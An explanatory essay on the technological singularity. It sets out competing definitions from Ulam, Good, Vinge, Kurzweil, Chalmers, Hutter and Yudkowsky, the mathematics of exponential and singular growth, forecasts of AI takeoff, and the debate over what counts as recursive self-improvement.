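# The technological singularity: what the concept means and why it cannot be modelled like an ordinary technology project

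## What does a singularity forecast try to predict?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which technological change exceeds people's ability to predict or control it. In most current versions of the idea, researchers build an artificial intelligence (AI) system good enough to help with AI research, its help leads to a better system that can help more, and progress speeds up as this repeats. The term has never had one agreed meaning. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists several definitions. Some require only that change becomes very fast, while others require somebody to create a mind more intelligent than any person's.

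People who forecast technology usually want a date, such as when a bridge will open. The forecaster lists the remaining work, estimates the crew's pace, and divides the work by the pace. Suppose 36 months of work remain at the present pace, and new equipment doubles the pace after a year. The last 24 months of work then take 12, and the bridge opens a year early. The method still works, because progress on the bridge does not change how fast the crew builds.

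A singularity forecast mainly predicts how fast AI will improve once it matches human researchers. Two forecasters might agree to the month on when AI will reach that point, yet one might expect AI far beyond human ability by the following summer while the other expects chip shortages, hard problems and decades of ordinary work. Forecasters use separate terms for these questions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "timelines" for the dates at which AI reaches certain milestones and "takeoff" for the period between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human ability. The two affect each other. If AI speeds up research before it reaches a milestone, the milestone comes sooner, so anyone who predicts a date also assumes something about the speed, even if they don't state it.

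By December 2026 this has become a practical matter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude did the rating, and people were involved in all the work it rated. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless development is deliberately slowed.

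### What goes into AI research

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer adjusts those numbers using examples until the function's outputs become useful. Better systems come from more computing power ("compute"), better algorithms, better data, and the work of the researchers who decide what to try.

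Compute is the easiest of these to count because someone has to pay for it. *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

Algorithms and data are harder to count, so researchers usually convert both into compute. A training method that reaches the same capability with half the arithmetic has the same effect as doubling a laboratory's chips. Researchers multiply the real compute by this efficiency gain and call the product "effective compute". Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Over that interval, a laboratory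 that quadrupled its training compute in a year would have between 8 and 200 times last year's effective compute. The published estimates that Ho collected for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, vary even more, from 1.1 times a year to 300.

"Algorithmic progress" may also be a poor name for these gains. Ho suspects that much of the improvement comes from data. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train.

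The inputs also don't simply multiply together the way the arithmetic of effective compute implies. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a small training scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times more compute. Some ideas mainly help laboratories that can run them at large scale, so a surge of new ideas without new chips might produce less progress than the past record suggests.

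Researchers are the input that matters most for the singularity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides their work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, monitoring the training) and research proper, which means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Until recently only people could do either, so a laboratory that wanted more of it had to hire. An AI researcher is a program, so a laboratory can run more copies by buying chips or by making each copy use less compute. Several of the models that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reviews therefore represent the supply of research labour as compute multiplied by efficiency. Research improves efficiency, and greater efficiency now supplies more research, a feedback loop that building a bridge doesn't have.

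### AGI, superintelligence and capability measures

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Neither term sets a precise threshold, because neither specifies which people, which tasks or at what cost. Researchers also disagree about what to test. Most would look at how many tasks a system can do, but François Chollet, an AI researcher whose view *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites, would look at how efficiently it learns new ones. A system that needed a huge number of examples to learn each skill could do well by the first standard and badly by Chollet's.

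Forecasters who need a firmer definition often define a milestone by a hypothetical choice. The AI Futures Project uses "Automated Coder" for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company is unlikely to face exactly that choice, but its managers could say which option they would choose. For the most advanced milestone, Lifland and colleagues use "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

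To draw a curve of progress, a forecaster also needs a measure of each system's capability, written as A in the models in later sections. The simplest measure is the percentage of tasks a system gets right on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. But the best systems now reach the top of many benchmarks within a year or two, after which the percentage can't show further improvement. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one open-ended score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. These scores rank the two systems, but the 1% difference between them does not mean that GPT-6 Astra is 1% more intelligent.

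METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates another measure with more intuitive units, called the "time horizon". This is the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours.

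Even with a good measure, a forecaster must decide which value counts as the milestone, because extrapolating the curve does not show where to stop. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they do not know what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

### Linear, exponential and faster

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in each period. It grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in each period, so it always doubles in the same amount of time, called its doubling time. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate keeps rising, so that the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1.

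| Months elapsed | Gains 1 a year | Doubles every year | Doublings take 12, 9, 7 and 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 28 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 8 |
| 33 | 3.75 | 6.7 | 16 |

After a year the three are indistinguishable. By month 33 the last column is more than twice the one beside it and more than four times the linear one. The gap is also widening quickly, because a quantity that doubles every five months grows more than fivefold in a year. The linear quantity grows more and more slowly in percentage terms, taking one year to go from 1 to 2, two more to reach 4 and another four to reach 8.

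The time horizons above grew from an hour and a half to twelve hours in a year. That is a factor of eight, or three doublings, which means one doubling every four months. This matches the trend Anthropic reports, down from an earlier doubling time of seven months, but the match is partly luck. The previous year's jump, from four minutes to an hour and a half, was more than four doublings, so analysts fit trends through many models instead of comparing two. A singularity forecast is about changes like this fall in doubling time. A similar acceleration appears in the Epoch index, where the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

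In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff offered a simple mechanism for why doublings would get shorter, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells. Suppose AI systems do the work of making computers faster, and run on the computers they improve. Each doubling of computer speed doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. On a graph, computer speed rises ever more steeply towards a vertical line at year four, passing every finite value before then. Mathematicians call such a line a vertical asymptote, and growth towards one is singular growth.

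The asymptote is the date at which the equation predicts infinite capability, which hardly anyone expects a real machine to reach. The equation must stop describing the world by then, because something it leaves out, such as a limit on chips, data or the speed of experiments, will have slowed growth. Modellers hope the equation fits well for some useful period before that.

The last column of the table could be the start of such a curve. Each doubling takes about three-quarters as long as the one before, or roughly 12, 9, 6.75 and 5 months. If that pattern continued forever, all the doublings would take 48 months in total, and the asymptote would be at the end of year four. But if training a new system takes some minimum time, the doublings might settle at five months each. The table would look the same, but later growth would be exponential, extremely fast but with no asymptote. Four doublings,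 or any finite run of data, aren't enough to tell which will happen unless one already trusts the rule behind the data.

Super-exponential growth can also accelerate forever without reaching a vertical asymptote. If a quantity grows at a continuously compounded rate of 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on, then after t months it has multiplied by roughly e^(0.05t²). It eventually overtakes every exponential, yet it is finite on every date. Progress can also be alarming without continuing to accelerate. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up stopped there, the growth curve would keep its old shape, but each calendar year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

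Whether growth counts as linear, exponential or super-exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. The best chess programs' Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line, so some writers describe progress in computer chess as linear. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that general measures of AI have the same problem, with less agreement about which scale is the natural one. Singular growth depends less on the choice of scale. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm, and a forecaster who predicts an asymptote on one of these scales has therefore predicted it on the other. A forecaster who predicts only super-exponential growth has to specify the scale.

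## What have proponents meant by the singularity?

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word's best-known early appearance is in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. He wrote that the trend seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which familiar human affairs could not continue.

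That one sentence is all Ulam reports of the conversation. It doesn't mention thinking machines, a mechanism or a date. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches neither a finite value nor infinity. Both men would have known this, but Ulam seems to be using the phrase loosely, for a limit on how long life can go on as people know it. He doesn't say which human affairs would have to stop, so an observer couldn't confirm that the limit had arrived. A strict reader could argue that the industrial revolution already qualified. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, gives a clearer version, in which progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". But Danaylov calls this von Neumann's "alleged" definition, and the words aren't in Ulam's sentence.

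The British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces this mechanism to a piece Good wrote in 1959, but later writers quote the 1965 version, which the website organism.earth reproduces.

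Good's definition combines an event with a process. The event is the arrival of a machine that outperforms every person at every intellectual activity, so a single activity in which one gifted person still did better would mean the event had not happened. The process, an intelligence explosion, requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. It could therefore start before anyone agreed that an ultraintelligent machine existed. The evidence for it would be a series of machines, each designed by the one before and each better than people could have designed.

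In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) incorrectly predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century. He was more accurate about its design, expecting it to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's leading systems. He declined to speculate about later machines because ultraintelligent machines would design them: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

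Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made that kind of ignorance part of the definition. In a 1983 magazine piece that Danaylov quotes, Vinge compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole and wrote that it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the idea its standard form. Greater-than-human intelligence would cause the transition, and it might come from computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. The result would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

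Vinge's account gives an observer two tests. One is whether somebody has created a superhuman mind, and the other is whether old models have stopped working. Vinge expected both to happen together, so he didn't have to say which was decisive, although he called superhumanity the essence of the matter. But either could happen without the other. A machine might outthink everyone while the economy stayed roughly forecastable, and a world war could make the future unforecastable without any intelligent machine.

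Vinge's predictions about dates and signs were unusually concrete for this literature. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, a window with four years left in December 2026. As it approached, he expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas to spread faster. If no singularity was coming, he expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the growing complexity of design. The positive signs are weak evidence, though, because they would also appear if automation advanced steadily and no runaway followed.

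### Hard and soft takeoff

In slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) divided singularities by how long the transition takes. In a soft takeoff it takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff it takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious precursors. A transition of several months fits neither description. Vinge saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff, but he compared a hard one to an avalanche or an earthquake and thought it quite possibly beyond any rational planning.

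Forecasters can use data from a soft takeoff to correct a bad model while the takeoff is under way, but they would have no such data in a hard takeoff as Vinge defines it. This also makes the idea of a hard takeoff difficult to refute, because someone who expected one would predict a long period of data with no sign of it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has the soft kind in mind. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and described wonders becoming routine as they arrive. By "event horizon" he seems to mean a point of no return. He can't mean a limit on prediction, because the same essay forecasts what AI will do in 2026 and 2027.

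That is closer to the physics. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and nothing inside it can escape. A commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to the singularity posted online for criticism, pointed out that physicists can predict very well what happens to something crossing the horizon. Their theories fail only at or near the singularity itself. Altman's claim is hard to test, because it is unclear what observation would have shown that such a gentle takeoff had not yet started.

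### Kurzweil's smooth curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* did much to popularise the term, defines the singularity as a period when technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed" (quoted by Danaylov). People living through such a period could hardly confirm that the transformation was irreversible, though they could measure the speed of change.

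Kurzweil also gives a date, which IBM's *What is the technological singularity?* reports as 2045. In the book, he predicts that the non-biological intelligence created that year will be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing. He expects people to keep up by merging with the machines.

The date comes from what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, which Sandberg (2010) describes in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Each stage of technology produces methods that help create the next, so progress is exponential. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises exponentially. Any particular approach, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and then a new approach replaces it and growth continues.

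These curves contain no mathematical singularity. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, writes this type of growth as A = e^(e^(c+kt)), where t is time and c and k are constants. The exponent grows exponentially, so A grows extremely fast, but it is still finite at every date. For example, if A starts at 10 and its number of zeros doubles every decade, it reaches 100 after ten years, 10,000 after twenty, 100 million after thirty and 10^16 after forty.

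The year 2045 is when the curve crosses a threshold that Kurzweil chose, and nothing in the curve's shape singles out that year either. If machine intelligence doubled every year, setting the threshold at a million times all human intelligence instead of a billion would bring the singularity forward by about ten years. Given an agreed way to measure the power of all human intelligence, an observer could check whether the curve had crossed the threshold, but two people could disagree about where to set it while predicting the same future.

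### Chalmers's argument

Philosophers mostly ignored the singularity until Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, presented it as an argument with numbered premises. Chalmers distinguishes three senses of the word. The loose sense covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The strict sense requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity. Chalmers adopts a moderate sense, which he considers the core one and which refers to Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence go to infinity.

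The argument uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. To count as AI++, a system must be at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Leaving out the qualifications, it runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
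4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, a more conservative timeline than Vinge's or Kurzweil's.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, partly because nobody was close to finding the right algorithms. Lifland and colleagues now expect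 something comparable in 2027.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level system. If the method is extendible, meaning that its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems, AI+ should follow. Machine learning probably qualifies, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain simulation doesn't obviously qualify, because beyond a certain point, improving the simulation only makes it match the brain more closely.

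The third premise is Good's reasoning in the form of a mathematical induction. The first AI+ is more intelligent than the system or person that created it by some amount. If it can create a successor that improves on it by at least as much, and each successor can do the same, then enough steps will reach any level of intelligence. If each system is 10% more intelligent than the last, for instance, 49 steps multiply intelligence by more than 100.

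This argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers doesn't prove it and lists ways it might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains would then compound to only about 21%, however many generations followed. A critic can therefore accept that machines will surpass people, and even that machines will design machines, and still reject the conclusion.

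Some critics also doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. This is a good reply, but it narrows the conclusion. An explosion in programming ability would spread to science only if better programmers (or the systems they build) are also better scientists. Chalmers finds it more plausible that scientific ability would rise with programming ability than that happiness would.

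Nobody has an instrument that could detect the threshold at the end of the process Chalmers describes, but the steps leading to it are easier to observe. The most informative observation would be an AI-designed system that was more capable than anything people could have designed, and that then designed a better successor than its own designer could have. We would learn more about the proportionality thesis from two or three such steps than from any single impressive machine, although diminishing returns could still set in at the next step.

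### Infinite progress in finite time

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) keeps the strict sense of "singularity" and separates it from looser ones. It defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level, and a singularity as an infinite change in some observable quantity in a finite time. An "intelligence singularity" would therefore mean infinite intelligence by some definite date, which makes this the most event-like of the definitions.

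Hutter, like Chalmers, also separates intelligence from speed. Chalmers adds intelligence to Solomonoff's example of ever-faster computers. He supposes that each machine takes two years of its own working time to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Both speed and intelligence then pass every finite level within four calendar years, but speed grows much faster. After ten generations, a day and a half before the end of year four, the machines are about a thousand times as fast as at the start and only 2.6 times as intelligent. For intelligence to rise a hundredfold, the machines would have to become hundreds of trillions of times faster. Physical limits would matter long before speed or intelligence became infinite.

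Hutter agrees that the laws of physics will probably prevent a true singularity, but asks who could witness one if it were possible. He imagines machines converting a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, which house a society of software minds. People outside could record events and replay them slowly, but would fall further and further behind. Efficient minds would also compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise, so from outside the society might come to resemble an odd physical process. The minds inside might not notice any explosion either, if everything around them sped up as much as they did.

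No observation could confirm the strict definition, because every measurement is finite. An observer could find only that growth had followed a curve with a vertical asymptote up to the latest measurement. Kendiukhov nevertheless prefers this definition because it avoids arguments about thresholds. A quantity that goes to infinity passes any threshold someone might choose. That is an advantage in a model, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the singularity has happened.

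Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use and noted that few if any writers considered infinite progress plausible. The possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory places infinite progress in the final moments of a collapsing universe. According to Sandberg, because of the name, many people have assumed that every version involves a mathematical singularity and dismissed them all as unphysical.

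Some of the other meanings on Sandberg's list are nearly opposites. For one group of writers, the singularity is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when technology advances fastest and begins to slow down. Observers could identify that point only afterwards, from the slowdown. For another group, growing interconnection makes society more productive and less stable until a crisis ends the old pattern. A third group means a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells joined into animals. Sandberg also describes a singularity without acceleration, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below the human level. People pay little attention to differences between machines of low intelligence, so they see almost no progress for decades, and then machines pass through the narrow human range in what looks like a sudden leap.

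### Three schools

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky grouped the main views of the singularity into three schools. He belongs to the third, and he gives each school a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
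| Event horizon | Minds smarter than people will make a future that is different in kind | Only an equally smart mind could know what they will do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and intelligence surges to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

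Someone who believes any one of the three core claims has some reason to believe the other two. If technology accelerates, people will reach the means of improving intelligence sooner than they expect. Improved intelligence then becomes a new cause of acceleration, and a world made by smarter minds is likely to be strange.

The strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends the trend in computer speed to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI. According to the strong event-horizon claim, nobody can predict anything about 2099. According to the strong explosion claim, the trend will break upwards well before then, because the researchers will be running at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. These two claims are also hard to reconcile with each other. The explosion claim holds that intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits, which is a fairly detailed prediction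 about what happens after superhuman minds arrive.

A defender of smooth curves can reply to the explosion school that past growth already includes the help engineers got from each generation of better tools, so AI may be only the next tool that keeps growth on the same curve. Yudkowsky would reply that human brains did the thinking throughout that history, and that AI changes this. If AI takes over most of the research, the smooth-curve school has the better case if some fixed measure keeps growing along its old curve, and the explosion school does if the measure climbs clearly above it. The old curve need not be a plain exponential, since Kurzweil already expects the growth rate to rise.

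Yudkowsky classifies the ideas more precisely than the people who hold them. In his 1993 essay, Vinge quotes Good with approval and calls an intellectual runaway the essence of the singularity, so Danaylov puts Vinge in both the second and third schools.

### Does "smarter than us" mean "unpredictable by us"?

The strong event-horizon claim matters most for forecasting because, if it is true, nobody can forecast past the first superhuman mind. The argument for it comes from chess. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could make those moves and so play as well as Deep Blue. A weaker player therefore can't predict all the moves of a stronger one.

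This is correct, but it applies only to the moves. A spectator who barely knows the rules can still predict the winner from the players' ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and with an 800-point lead the ratio is about a hundred to one. The spectator doesn't need to foresee the stronger player's moves, because even the surprising ones are good and lead toward the expected result. If something is smarter than people, it therefore follows that they can't predict the means it will use, but they may still be able to predict the outcome.

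Chess is easier to predict, though, because the spectator knows from past games which player is stronger and also knows what each player wants. In 1997 nobody knew with much confidence whether Deep Blue was stronger than its opponent, and it won the six-game match by a single point. Goals matter too. Somebody who doesn't know which colour the stronger player has can't name the winning colour, and people might be in that position with a superintelligence whose goals they did not understand. A forecaster who knew its goals could say a good deal about the outcome, even without understanding its methods.

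Vinge's best defence is his example of a dog's mind. He distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind. Speeding up a dog's mind, he suggests, would not produce human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. A chess amateur shares a grandmaster's concept of winning, whereas a dog has no concept of a mortgage. It may learn to predict when its owner comes home without ever being able to form a true belief about why. If superintelligences differ from people as people differ from dogs, people today may lack the concepts to state some of the most important facts about the future.

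That is still far from absolute unpredictability, since the dog correctly predicts when the door will open. People can likewise use physics to make some predictions. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, as Sandberg notes. Any growth that needs more and more matter must therefore eventually become slower than exponential, however intelligent the civilisation is. Sandberg adds that this limit might not apply to knowledge, although the amount of information that fits in a given region of space is also finite. Hutter expects outsiders to be able to track coarse statistical properties of a machine society long after they stop understanding it.

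Vinge didn't hold the absolute version consistently. In the 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. By 2005, Vinge was saying that what lies beyond the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". This weaker claim is much easier to defend, and it makes the horizon a matter of degree. People were never good at predicting the world 25 years ahead. Forecasters could measure how many years ahead they still do better than guesswork by publishing dated predictions and scoring them as the dates pass. If that number shrank, it would be evidence that the horizon was getting closer. The number would also depend on who was forecasting. Vinge hoped that people working closely with computers might keep up with events for longer.

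Even the absolute version would allow people to forecast when superhuman AI will arrive, as Vinge himself did, because people are still doing much of the work that leads up to it. After that, a forecaster may be able to say that a more capable system will probably solve a given problem, and to put limits on the energy and matter it can use. But the forecaster can't list the steps in research done by a smarter mind, because a less intelligent one can't predict them. Somebody planning a bridge needs such a list to estimate how much work remains.

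## How does recursive self-improvement differ from gradual progress?

The feedback loop that Good described is now usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. AI companies and their critics both use the term, but they don't all mean the same thing by it, so two people who agree about what AI systems do today can still disagree about whether RSI has begun or is years away.

### Definitions of RSI

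Yudkowsky reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that improve their own capacity to improve. He gives an example in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which collects the posts from his 2008 public debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming job, except that the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory. If it writes a better one, it can install it and work on every later problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky argues that people have never done anything like this, because even writing and science left their brains much as they were.

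In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) apply a similar standard to current systems. In weak recursive self-improvement (RSI), a system gets better at its tasks by a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. In strong RSI, the method of improvement gets better too. They class nearly all current language models and agents as weak, and conclude that no deployed system has convincingly achieved strong RSI. The experimental Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer because it rewrites the code that organises its own work, but people must still supply the benchmarks and scoring rules used to judge whether a change has helped.

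*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for any case in which AI contributes to making better AI, even if people still do almost all the work. The AI may edit its own files or build a new system, and the gains may explode or quickly fizzle out. The essay's examples include a 2016 project that used AI to find better ways of training neural networks, so by this definition RSI is about ten years old. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, defines RSI almost as broadly, as "when AI systems help train their successors".

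Anthropic uses the strictest definition of RSI, a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company says that AI has not reached that point, although Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. On those facts, RSI has begun by the inclusive definition but not by the strict one, because people were still choosing the goals. Yudkowsky's definition is harder to apply because it depends on whether Claude's code made the next Claude better at improving AI, which can't be determined from the amount of code it wrote.

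Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense is an event that people might recognise when it happened, but much of the acceleration could come earlier. Anthropic describes a possible future in which AI does most of the development work while people set the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or more, even though strict recursive self-improvement would not have started.

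### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. When Claude helps to build the next Claude, the old model doesn't change. The new model is a different set of numbers, produced by a training run that staff planned, on chips that other companies made, with data that people helped to write and select. The old model has therefore improved something other than itself. The process is self-improvement if the "self" means the whole company, but in that sense any toolmaker that uses its own tools also improves itself.

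Salvaggio is mainly concerned with judgement. An improvement loop needs a signal that separates good changes from bad. In coding and mathematics, a computer can often supply it by checking whether a program runs or an answer is correct. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a research question is worth asking, so people are part of the loop because they make that judgement. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, because agents that are copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas. In an experiment Salvaggio cites, AI agents tackled the questions behind human researchers' unpublished papers, and those researchers graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but persisted with approaches that had obviously failed.

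This is good evidence that those agents could not have run a laboratory alone. It is weaker evidence against an acceleration, because a self-improvement loop can speed up with people in it if their work doesn't delay the rest. Good's argument also doesn't require a machine to improve itself, since it can design a better machine instead.

### One-off gains and compounding gains

Imagine a research group that produces ten results a year, and four ways its next decade might go.

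- **No tool.** The group carries on at the same speed.
- **One-off gain.** After a year it buys software that doubles its speed and never changes again.
- **Shrinking gains.** It builds its own tool and uses each year's results to upgrade it. The first upgrade adds five results a year, and each later upgrade adds half as much as the one before.
- **Compounding gains.** It also upgrades its own tool every year, but each upgrade makes the group 50% faster than it was the year before.

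| Results produced in | No tool | One-off gain | Shrinking gains | Compounding gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Year 3 | 10 | 20 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| Year 5 | 10 | 20 | 19.4 | 50.6 |
| Year 10 | 10 | 20 | 20.0 | 384 |
| All ten years | 100 | 190 | 180 | 1,133 |

In year 2 the bought software looks like the best choice, and nobody could distinguish shrinking gains from compounding ones. The group with shrinking gains improves its own tool with its own results every year, so its work is recursive in the inclusive sense. Yet it ends up no faster than the group that bought software off the shelf. Only the compounding group has the feedback that Good described. (The example fixes the upgrades at one a year. If a faster group could also upgrade more often, growth would be faster still.)

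Even the last column doesn't prove that there is feedback, because a group whose supplier sent it a 50% better tool every year would produce the same numbers without contributing to the tool. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) suggests testing for feedback by adding some output for free and seeing whether later output grows faster. Suppose each group receives an extra year's results at the start of year 5, enough for one more upgrade. The compounding group becomes 50% faster for that year and every year after it. The group with shrinking gains becomes less than 2% faster, and the group with the outside supplier doesn't speed up.

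Yudkowsky's example is a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays him annually. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings only once. If he instead held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested four-fifths of the interest, his investment would grow by 4% a year and double in about 18 years.

In some existing software, the gains from self-improvement soon stop. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can also run it on its own code. This speeds up the compiler once, but repeating the process brings no further gain. Language models can also criticise and rewrite their own answers, but Zhang and colleagues report that the gains from Self-Refine, a well-known version of this method, level off after a few rounds. Models often make their reasoning worse when they revise it without outside information about which answers are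 right.

### Why recursive progress can be gradual

"Recursive" describes what causes progress, and "gradual" describes how quickly or smoothly it happens. The balance of a savings account that pays 2% compound interest grows recursively, but it takes 35 years to double. Progress can also jump without any feedback, as when a laboratory rents ten times as many chips and trains a much better model.

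Much ordinary technology helps to improve itself. Engineers use computers to design computer chips, for example, so better chips help them design the next ones. To judge how strong this effect is, Yudkowsky asks in *Sustained Strong Recursion* what would happen if Intel's engineers in 2008 had to use computers from 1998. He guesses that the time chips take to double in power would rise from 18 months to about 19, and that computers from 2018 might cut it to 17. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such old machines, and Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many of them together, but neither had figures from Intel.

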